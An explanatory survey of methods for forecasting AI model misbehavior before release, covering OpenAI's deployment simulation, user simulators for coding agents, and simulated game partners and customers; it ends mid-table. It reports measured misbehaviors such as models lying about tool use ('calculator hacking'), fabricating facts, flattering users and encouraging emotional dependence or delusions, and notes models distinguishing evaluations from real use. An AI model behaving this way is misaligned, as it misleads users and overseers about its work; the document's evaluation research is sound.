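Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. They finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results, and made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

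They compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six Challenging Prompts failures were on extremism, where every model scored 0.0%, so the test predicted no change. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

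A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories of misbehavior but slightly less accurate on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This advantage is of limited use to a developer, who doesn't know before a release which rates will change.

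The table shows six of the 20 categories, with the most accurate forecasts first. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
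| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, implying that the behavior would almost disappear when its rate actually tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method at present. However, they found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

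Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The company doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Real conversations are useful for testing partly because models seldom classify them as evaluations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from every group of traditional evaluations.

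OpenAI has used the method for releases. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that, without other safeguards, graders would flag about 0.056% of replies as possible harassment, and warned that some of its estimates had "significant biases". Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### Out-of-date conversations and unrealistic tests

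A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. It can also be wrong because the test runs the model differently from the live service. For example, a web search might return different results in the test.

To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to two sets of prefixes in the test environment. One set came from GPT-5.2's conversations and the other from GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. The table illustrates the comparison with invented rates.

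| Source of the prefixes | Where GPT-5.4 replied | Bad replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's conversations | Test environment | 10 |
| GPT-5.4's conversations | Test environment | 12 |
| GPT-5.4's conversations | Live service | 30 |

Only the conversations differ between the rates of 10 and 12, so out-of-date conversations make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.2. Only the environment differs between 12 and 30, so the unrealistic test makes it too low by a further factor of 2.5. Multiplying the two gives the whole error:

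30 / 10 = (12 / 10) × (30 / 12) = 1.2 × 2.5 = 3

The errors can also partly cancel out. If GPT-5.4 had given 18 bad replies per 100,000 on the old conversations, the whole error would be 30 / 18, or about 1.7, even though the test environment would be no more realistic.

In the real results, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. So changes in what people wrote can explain only a small part of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this mismatch.

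Tools are a harder problem, because a new model can't safely edit files or send messages on live systems during a test. For coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool results. A model then had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

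The figure of 2.5 is rare direct evidence of how much out-of-date user behavior matters. Unlike GPT-5.2's conversations, GPT-5.4's own conversations include people's reactions to its earlier replies and the effects of anything they had learned about the model by then. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the season and the news. Together, these differences changed GPT-5.4's measured rate of misbehavior by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category.

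In the worst category, the error from out-of-date conversations alone could hide a typical change between models. In 22 of the 27 comparisons of disallowed content, the real rate changed by less than a factor of 2.5 from one model to the next.

The comparison also covers only one pair of fairly similar models. It leaves out slower adaptation because it covers only the period from one to three weeks after release. It measures how often the model misbehaved, not how much users changed. People could start telling GPT-5.4 far more about their private lives without affecting any of the 20 rates.

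Williams and colleagues warn that their results "should not be read as evidence of robustness" to large jumps in what models can do. For instance, if a new chatbot could make phone calls, people would ask it for things that appear nowhere in the old conversations.

Misbehavior rates also drift while the model stays the same. In the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this drift may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions. The researchers suggest that using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

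### Older conversations from WildChat

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset. In 2023 and 2024, its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to the release of their anonymized conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

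Forecasts from WildChat were weaker but still informative. Their average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent OpenAI data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

The two sources differ in more than age. WildChat users knew that others might read their conversations, which may have put them off sensitive topics. The conversations are also short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the conversations in its sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% were just a single greeting. The weaker forecasts therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost through age alone.

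Sheahan and Carroll tested two more models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast was 10 bad replies per 100,000, the real rate could be 1 or 100. Errors were much larger in six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools. WildChat's simple chats rarely involve such work.

### Harms that depend on what the user does next

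*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) discusses harms that develop through repeated use, such as overreliance and manipulation. Deployment simulation can detect harmful behavior that appears only after several exchanges, because a prefix may contain a long conversation. In other cases, every reply is acceptable by itself and the harm comes from repetition, so a grader who looks for one bad reply will miss it.

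Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish what a model writes from how it affects people. A grader can recognize a reply that encourages dependence, but must study the user to learn whether they became dependent. OpenAI's "emotional reliance" category counts replies that encourage harmful dependence, regardless of what the user does afterward. A user might ignore such replies, or might come to depend on a chatbot that never wrote any.

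Replay can also give a wrong estimate of how many users will be vulnerable. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 recorded messages come from people whose delusions the old model has reinforced. The new model reinforces the delusion in 30% of its replies to these messages, so the forecast is 30 bad replies per 100,000. If the new model is better at steering people away from delusions early on, there might be 40 such messages per 100,000 after release, and 12 bad replies. If it is worse, there might be 300 such messages and 90 bad replies. The forecast is 30 in both cases because the recorded messages reflect users' states of mind in conversations with the old model.

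OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in both relevant categories. The real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast. The rate of reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs was 5.2 per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 3.1. Out-of-date conversations had no more than about a 2.5-fold effect in any category, so they can't explain all of the threefold error for emotional reliance and may explain little of it.

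*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows how a user and a chatbot can encourage each other. The study covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average.

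These were extreme cases, and many of the participants came from a support group, so the study doesn't show how common such conversations are. Moore and colleagues also point out that romantic messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. But if a chatbot's early replies help produce the user's later messages, a different chatbot would have received different messages.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it friendlier for some participants and more distant for others. In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but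 by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier versions. After four weeks, interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher among people who had used a friendlier version. In a separate trial where people used the chatbot only once, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. A test that ended after one conversation would have exaggerated the lasting appeal of the friendlier chatbots and probably missed most of their effect on attachment.

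Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In a four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users, Fang, Liu and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). But participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness or dependence may have led to the heavier use.

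A record of one conversation also doesn't show how often someone comes back. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, frequency of use and changes in use over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it at a later survey.

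Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that finding no bad replies in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. They say this holds even for samples of longer conversations if the tester grades only the final answer, as deployment simulation does. They also note that repeated use can help people, so a change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm.

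### More turns, but still no reaction

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single reply may miss how the user and the model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but later turns may still matter to users. The forecasts concern the share of bad replies, and a method could predict that share perfectly without showing whether anyone became more dependent on the model. Many prefixes also already include earlier turns.

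A tester can also grade several replies from the same recorded conversation. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *EUDAIMONIA* with 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns. They chose conversations where ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule, for example by flattering the user or claiming human experiences. At each user message, the model under test received the recorded conversation up to that point and wrote a reply.

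Grok-4.7, the best of the 16 models, broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of a separate set of opening messages. The rate rose partly because more replies give a model more chances to break a rule. A model with an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule in each reply has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three replies. Grading later turns also changed some models' rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in the longer conversations.

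The users in these conversations were responding to the original ChatGPT. At each turn, the tested model received ChatGPT's earlier replies instead of its own, so its flattery could not build up or influence what the user wrote next.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) solves part of this problem by keeping the tested model's own replies in the conversation. But the user's messages are written in advance and arrive in a fixed order. Even if the chatbot gave advice that would have persuaded a real person to call a friend, the user's next message would stay the same.

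A tester who wants the user to respond to the new chatbot has to generate the user's messages during the test. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots this way, using simulated users with various psychological vulnerabilities. Mental-health risk typically built up over several turns. How closely this matches real conversations depends on whether vulnerable people would respond as the simulated users did.

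## Replaying coding sessions with a simulated user

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug. The agent fixes it and starts to commit the change to the project's history. The developer wants to read the code first and writes "don't commit yet". A tester later gives the same task to a new agent. Before trying to commit anything, this agent asks which of two fixes the developer would prefer.

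If the tester resends the recorded message, the agent's question goes unanswered. The agent also receives a warning about something it hasn't done, and may hold back a commit that the developer would have wanted later. If the tester counts corrections as a sign of poor work, the new agent loses points for the old agent's mistake. Later messages will probably fit even worse as the two sessions diverge.

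A tester can avoid the problem by stopping after one reply, as OpenAI does with old ChatGPT conversations. *VibeSWEBench* similarly takes coding sessions in which an agent failed and splits them into one-turn tasks, each of which keeps the corrections that people wrote. But testing a whole session requires a user simulator, a program that plays the part of the user.

### Choosing when to send a recorded message

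In June 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Meta published *SWE-Together*, a benchmark of 109 tasks. They started from 11,260 recorded sessions, about half of them from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions by open-source developers. They kept fewer than 1% because they needed sessions with a clear goal, a checkable result and code they could restore to its original state.

The new agent receives the restored code and the user's first message. After each of the agent's turns, a language model reads a summary of what the agent just did and an analysis of what prompted each of the user's recorded messages. It then either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. It should therefore send "don't commit yet" only if the new agent is about to commit.

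This simulated user does respond to the agent. Wu and colleagues scored the corrections each agent received, counting an explicit correction as 1 and a hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average correction score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with an average of 2.17. Across seven agents, those that solved more tasks tended to have lower correction scores (correlation −0.92).

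The simulator keeps the content and order of the recorded messages, so if the new agent makes a mistake that the old one never made, the recording may contain no message about it.

### Writing new messages from the user's aims

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) address this in *SWE-WhatIf*, published in November 2026. Their simulator writes new messages based on what the recorded user was trying to achieve:

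1. Before the test, a language model reads the recording and lists the user's aims. For each aim, it writes the criteria for satisfying it and any condition that led the user to raise it. A second model looks for errors in the list and a third corrects them.
2. After each turn by the new agent, a model judges which criteria the agent has met and which conditions have arisen.
3. Ordinary program code updates the status of each aim. An aim is blocked until its condition arises, then open until the simulated user raises it, and satisfied once the agent has met all its criteria. If later work undoes a criterion, it becomes unmet again.
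4. A model chooses what to ask for from the open aims and those with unmet criteria. It writes a message and rewords it in the user's style, for instance in lowercase or without "please".

One recorded user wanted a small change to a command-line tool. The table paraphrases the simulator's list for this session.

| Aim | Main criterion | When the user raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Print a help text when a command lacks certain options | The command works as before in all other cases | In the first message |
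| Put the change on a new branch, a separate line of the project's history | Nothing is committed anywhere else | At any time |
| Have the change reviewed | The review ends in a verdict | After the first aim is satisfied |
| Add a hint explaining why the help text appears | The addition is small | If a review suggests it |

In the replay, the new agent's first version also printed the help text when it shouldn't have, so the simulated user asked for a fix. The agent then couldn't run the review command the real user had used, and the simulated user told it to review the change itself. That review didn't suggest a hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In a second replay with the same agent, the review did suggest one, and the simulated user asked for it.

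The response rule p(u | h, a) gives the probability of the user's action *u* given the history *h* and the agent's action *a*. Resending the recorded messages fixes *u* in advance. SWE-Together lets the timing of *u* depend on *h* and *a*, and SWE-WhatIf lets its content depend on them too.

Much of the simulated user's behavior still depends only on the order in which aims are satisfied. Of the 230 conditions in the 89 sessions that Kim and colleagues used, 137 require only that another aim be satisfied first. The simulated user also always abandons a request after four turns without progress, while a real user might give up after one turn or insist for ten.

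### Similarity to real replies

Of the 89 sessions, 65 come from SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat. In one test, Kim and colleagues gave each simulator the recorded conversation up to each of 569 real replies and had it write its own reply. Another language model then scored how similar that reply was to the real one in content and in style. Kim and colleagues also scored runs of three replies together.

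They included two simpler simulators. SWE-Interact reveals the user's requirements in fixed stages. The goal-prompted simulator has the list of aims and criteria but no instructions about when to raise them. All scores are out of 100.

| Simulator | Content, one reply | Style, one reply | Content, three replies | Style, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.5 | 57.0 | 42.7 | 47.2 |
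| SWE-Together | 49.0 | 53.7 | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Interact | 36.3 | 33.6 | 40.0 | 22.8 |
| Goal-prompted | 36.6 | 16.1 | 42.2 | 7.4 |

SWE-WhatIf came first in every column, but for single replies its lead over SWE-Together was mostly in style. A content score of 50 is also not very high, since a reply that adds or leaves out a request gets that score. Over three replies, the goal-prompted simulator nearly matched SWE-WhatIf on content, probably because the scoring ignored the order of requests within the three turns and so didn't penalize a simulator for asking for everything at once.

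When the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some of the messages, SWE-WhatIf and SWE-Together did about equally well.

All these scores measure how well a simulator reproduces a user's replies to the recorded agent. As with simulated traffic, a simulator that matches the recording closely may still respond unrealistically when the agent does something else.

### Agents that avoid or repeat a mistake

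Kim and colleagues therefore also tested whether the simulated users respond to a change in the agent's behavior. They call this an adaptation test, although the simulated users keep the same response rule and only their reactions can change.

A language model listed everything the recorded agent did that the user objected to. For each item, it wrote the new agent one instruction to repeat the behavior and one to avoid it. For example, one recorded agent committed a set of changes without asking the user which ones to include. The "repeat" instruction was to commit them all, and the "avoid" instruction was to check with the user first.

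Each simulator then replayed every session twice with the "repeat" agent and twice with the "avoid" agent. The researchers scored each replay by the share of the user's goals that the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user had to send. The "avoid" agent should usually score higher, because the user has less to complain about.

Comparing each "avoid" replay with each "repeat" replay gives four comparisons per session. If the "avoid" agent wins two, ties one and loses one, its win rate is 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. A simulator that does not distinguish between the agents should give about 50%.

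The average win rate was 66.3% with SWE-WhatIf, significantly above chance, and between 50.6% and 55.6% with the three rival simulators. All the simulators faced agents with the same two sets of instructions, so the difference probably comes from how the simulated users behaved.

The researchers also checked 178 replays per simulator for errors. SWE-Together's simulated user was passive at some point in 96.1% of its replays, meaning it let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in, or carried on after the real user had stopped. In a quarter of the sessions, the "avoid" agent met more goals with SWE-Together but needed more messages.

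The 96.1% figure may overstate the problem. A language model labeled most of the errors by comparing each replay with the recording, in which the user was working with a different agent. If the real user stepped in because of a mistake that the new agent didn't make, the simulated user is right to stay silent. The definition of passivity makes no exception for such cases, although the definition of another error, leaving out a request, does.

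CooperBench's *User.skill* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a recorded session in which an agent wiped out a developer's unsaved work, and the developer interrupted it and swore at it. When a simulated version of the developer worked with a new agent, nothing went wrong and the simulated developer stayed calm. The two sessions differed greatly, but that doesn't show that the simulator was unrealistic, because the simulated developer had no lost work to react to.

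### What a 66.3% win rate leaves open

Nobody observed the real users responding to the new agents. The researchers inferred that if a user objected to something, an agent that avoided it would serve that user better. This inference is reasonable, but it predicts only which agent should do better, not by how much.

Suppose a real user would send one extra message to an agent that repeats the mistake, while one simulator sends one and another sends five. If the agents meet the same goals, the "avoid" agent wins with both simulators, so both get a perfect score even though the second overreacts badly. We also don't know what win rate real users would have produced. SWE-WhatIf would be reacting too strongly if that rate were 60% and too weakly if it were 90%.

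The test also covers only mistakes that a recorded agent had already made. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user ignores anything for which the recording has no relevant evidence. Suppose a new agent fills the code with comments and the old one didn't. The log contains no reaction to this behavior, just as the junction log contained none to a car that goes first. The simulator treats the user as not minding, even if the real user would have been annoyed.

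Real users also change the code themselves, and *SWE-Touch* reports that they did so in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. The simulated users in SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf can't edit files, so they can't fix a small mistake without mentioning it, as a person might.

### Users who read replays of their own sessions

Kim and colleagues came closer to checking the simulator against real people in a study of 16 coding agent users. Each participant provided one of their recorded sessions and predicted how three named agents would rank on part of it. A simulated version of the participant then worked with each agent for up to three turns. The participant read the three replays without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again.

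Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. The most common lesson, which 12 mentioned, was that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough.

These changes are about what one would expect if the two rankings were unrelated. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so a random second ranking has a five in six chance of differing from the first. Among 16 people, about 13 would change their ranking, and 10 or 11 would change their first choice. So the participants predicted their own later rankings little better than random guessing would. They may have had wrong ideas about the agents, which the replays corrected. But the later rankings may also have depended on chance, because each agent had only one short run. Having participants rank a second set of replays with the same agents would help separate these explanations.

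Participants felt that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% did not. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that their simulated selves asked for things and reacted to the agent as they would. Three said that their simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go. One of these simulated users repeatedly asked for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

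The participants' judgments are better evidence about reactions than similarity to the recording, because they were judging simulated replies to the new agents. But people can recognize a plausible reply more easily than they can predict what they would have written. A stricter test would have participants write their own reply to the new agent before seeing the simulated one.

A simulator based on an old session can also go out of date. After reading the replays, 11 of the study's participants planned to choose models according to the task, and four planned to change how they instruct agents. If they follow through, their next sessions will differ from the recordings the researchers used to simulate them.

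### A simulator with a favorite agent

A simulated user can sound realistic and still make a comparison between agents unfair by treating one more kindly than the others. In November 2026, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues) tested whether existing checks would detect this.

They added ten faults to a working simulator and replayed the same real sessions with and without each one. One fault was favoritism, in which the simulated user excused a chosen agent's errors, accepted imperfect work from it and gave it warmer feedback. They applied four sets of evaluation measures from earlier research, including the one from SWE-Together. Three sets each detected five or six faults, and the fourth detected none. All four missed the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

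For example, two agents might each forget one of ten requirements. The simulated user tells the first agent what is missing and tells the second that the work looks great. Both messages are natural and on topic, so they would pass a check of style or subject matter, even though only the first agent receives a correction.

Kim and colleagues' test would probably miss favoritism too. Its two agents differ in their instructions, so a simulator could be equally lenient toward both and still tell them apart.

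Another of the ten faults can arise directly from using recordings. Zhou and colleagues had the simulator treat a user's dissatisfaction with the original agent as a permanent trait rather than a reaction, so it kept complaining to a new agent that had done everything right. Three of the four sets of measures detected this fault.

Zhou and colleagues' own method did detect favoritism, though only narrowly by their basic criterion. The method ranks agents by how satisfied the simulated users seem and compares the result with a ranking based on real users. Favoritism lowered the agreement between the two rankings by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a statistically uncertain 0.03 for the best earlier measure of this kind. In a second test, where every replay with the favored agent was biased, their method scored an unbiased set of replays above a biased one 99% of the time, compared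 with 64% for the best earlier measure. When only a tenth of those replays were biased, their method's rate fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The method also needs real users who have already worked with the agents. When Zhou and colleagues used it to compare six simulators, they based their reference ranking on about 1,000 real sessions for each of nine agents. A developer has no such sessions for an unreleased agent. They could check that the simulator ranks older agents correctly, but it might still rank the new one too high, for instance because the simulator and the new agent use models from the same company.

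Kim and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind by ranking five models as coding agents. Their ranking agreed with a ranking from real users' sessions on nine of ten pairs of models, while SWE-Together's agreed on eight. With so few models, a one-pair difference is weak evidence that SWE-WhatIf is the better simulator.

The results suggest that it matters whether simulated users react. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of the five models on the 35 tasks where none of the user's aims depended on something unexpected happening. It ranked fourth on the other 23, where the user might ask for more after a failed test or a critical review. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

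## Simulated partners, customers and patients compared with people

The coding users in the recordings never worked with the new agents. In studies of a cooking game, customer service and medical advice, researchers have had both simulated and real people use the same agents.

How closely a simulator needs to match people depends on what a developer wants to claim. Suppose people complete 50% of their tasks with agent A and 55% with agent B. The table shows invented results from three simulators.

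| | Agent A | Agent B | Average | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 5 points |
| Lenient simulator | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 5 points |
| Exaggerating simulator | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 25 points |
| Partial simulator | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | −5 points |

The lenient simulator makes both agents look too good but measures the gain from B correctly. The exaggerating simulator has the right average and ranks the agents correctly, but it shows a gain from B that is five times too large. The partial simulator also has the right average but ranks the wrong agent higher.

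If H is an agent's score with people, S its score with simulated people, and e the error S − H, then

S(B) − S(A) = [H(B) − H(A)] + [e(B) − e(A)]

An agent's simulated score is right only if its error, e, is zero. The simulated gain of one agent over another is right if both have the same error, however large. The ranking is right as long as the difference between their errors doesn't outweigh the true gain. A researcher who tests only one agent with people learns e for that agent, but not how much the two agents' errors differ.

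### Partners in a cooking game

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen. In a simplified version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. They lose time if they block each other or both do the same job.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used this game to study agents that cooperate with people. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and divided the recordings into two halves. They trained a model on each half to imitate the players by predicting a player's next move from the state of the kitchen. They used one model as a practice partner for a new agent and kept the other out of the agent's training so that it could stand in for a human in the test.

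An agent that had practiced only with copies of itself and one that had practiced in a small group of other agents both scored very well when paired with their own kind, but far worse with the held-out human model. The agent that had practiced with a human model did much better with the held-out one.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Across all five kitchens, its lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant. The overall ranking was the same as with the held-out model, but the lead was smaller.

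Carroll and colleagues suspect that the lead shrank because people adapted. In one kitchen, the agents trained without a human model always took the same route to deliver soup, even when their partner was in the way. People noticed this during the game and kept clear. In another kitchen, these agents kept moving around the counter in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. The held-out model couldn't adjust to such habits because its response rule was fixed, so it probably made these agents look worse than they were with people, like the exaggerating simulator in the table.

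Other differences between the two tests could have changed the size of the lead. The held-out model was trained on the same kind of data and with the same method as the practice partner, which gave the agent trained with that partner an advantage it didn't have with people. The researchers also improved the agents' training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations.

Some participants didn't try to cook. They watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. The researchers excluded 41 games, including these and some that were incomplete. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the agent that had practiced with copies of itself fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding such games makes sense for measuring cooperation, but it also removes the people who least resemble the models.

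*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with newer agents. Its method beat three others in all five test kitchens when the partner was a human model, but with 20 real people it won in four and lost in the hardest.

### Human models that get stuck

The 2019 imitation models sometimes got stuck. Two of them might keep walking into each other, so the researchers made any model that stayed in the same place for three time steps take a random action. In one set of experiments, where all the players always chose their most likely action, pairs got into loops that lasted for the rest of the game. Like planners that imitate a recorded driver, the models could drift into situations their training didn't cover.

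Researchers now often let an imitation model practice the game as well, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They trained imitation models on 147,621 games from a Hanabi website, then had each model play with copies of itself while minimizing

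(1 − λ) · L + λ · D

Here L is the usual training loss for playing well, and D measures how far the model's action probabilities have moved from those of the original imitation model. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training holds the model to human habits.

The practice nearly eliminated the worst failures. A Hanabi team scores zero if it makes three mistakes. In three-player games among copies of themselves, the two imitation models scored zero 76% and 66% of the time before practice, and 0.3% and 0.2% of the time afterward. But the models became slightly worse at predicting people's moves. One of the three-player models went from correctly predicting about 51% of moves in unseen human games to 43%. So, as with traffic models, the model that fits the recordings best is not necessarily the best stand-in for a person.

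The improved models use everything that has happened so far in the game, so they can respond when a partner plays in an unfamiliar way. Unlike a regular human partner, they don't learn from one game to the next.

Dizdarević and colleagues offer these models as standard test partners and keep them on their own server so that developers can't train against them. In two-player games, the best agent used no human data and scored 21.04 out of 25 on average. An agent trained with the 2019 Overcooked method on a small sample of human games scored 19.41, and one that only imitated that sample scored 2.12.

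These scores don't show how well the agents would play with people, because no people took part. The researchers write that the "ultimate validation" of their models requires games with human participants. The players on the website also share conventions about what hints mean, so at best the models represent experienced players who know them, and a beginner would probably be a very different partner.

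### Customers with a list of requests

Tests of customer-service agents rely heavily on simulated users. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, a language model plays a customer by following written instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent can look up orders and change them. It succeeds if the store's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

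In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-4o as the agent on the same 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who updated the simulated customer between two tests could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

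They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks where the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks where it had always succeeded. Its average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The difference was fairly small because much larger differences in opposite directions partly canceled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%.

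The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to measure success with simulated customers. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the hardest group may include some tasks on which the agent was merely unlucky. In a second set of runs with simulated customers, the agent would probably have scored above zero on this group too. Luck can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because it would tend to move the score toward the average for all the retail tasks, which was about 68%. But each group contained only three tasks.

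The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 Black speakers were in that age group. The difference between dialects remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who relied on the simulated customers would have estimated the average success rate for the white speakers roughly correctly but missed the lower rate for the Black speakers.

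The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 22 of the simulated failures but only 11 of those with people, and the user alone for 18 of the simulated failures and 28 of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might therefore work on the agent's mistakes and neglect ways to help people who are unclear or leave something out. However, some of the human errors may come from the role-playing, because a participant can forget part of their instructions, while a real customer usually knows which keyboard they want.

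### Thirty-one simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger comparison that also included τ-bench's airline tasks. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States and had three of them attempt each of 165 tasks, for 495 conversations with the same agent, GPT-5.2. They then tested 31 language models in the role of the customer on the same tasks.

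The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues say the simulated customers create an "easy mode" because they provide all the details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent makes a mistake. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the models that played the customer.

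| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
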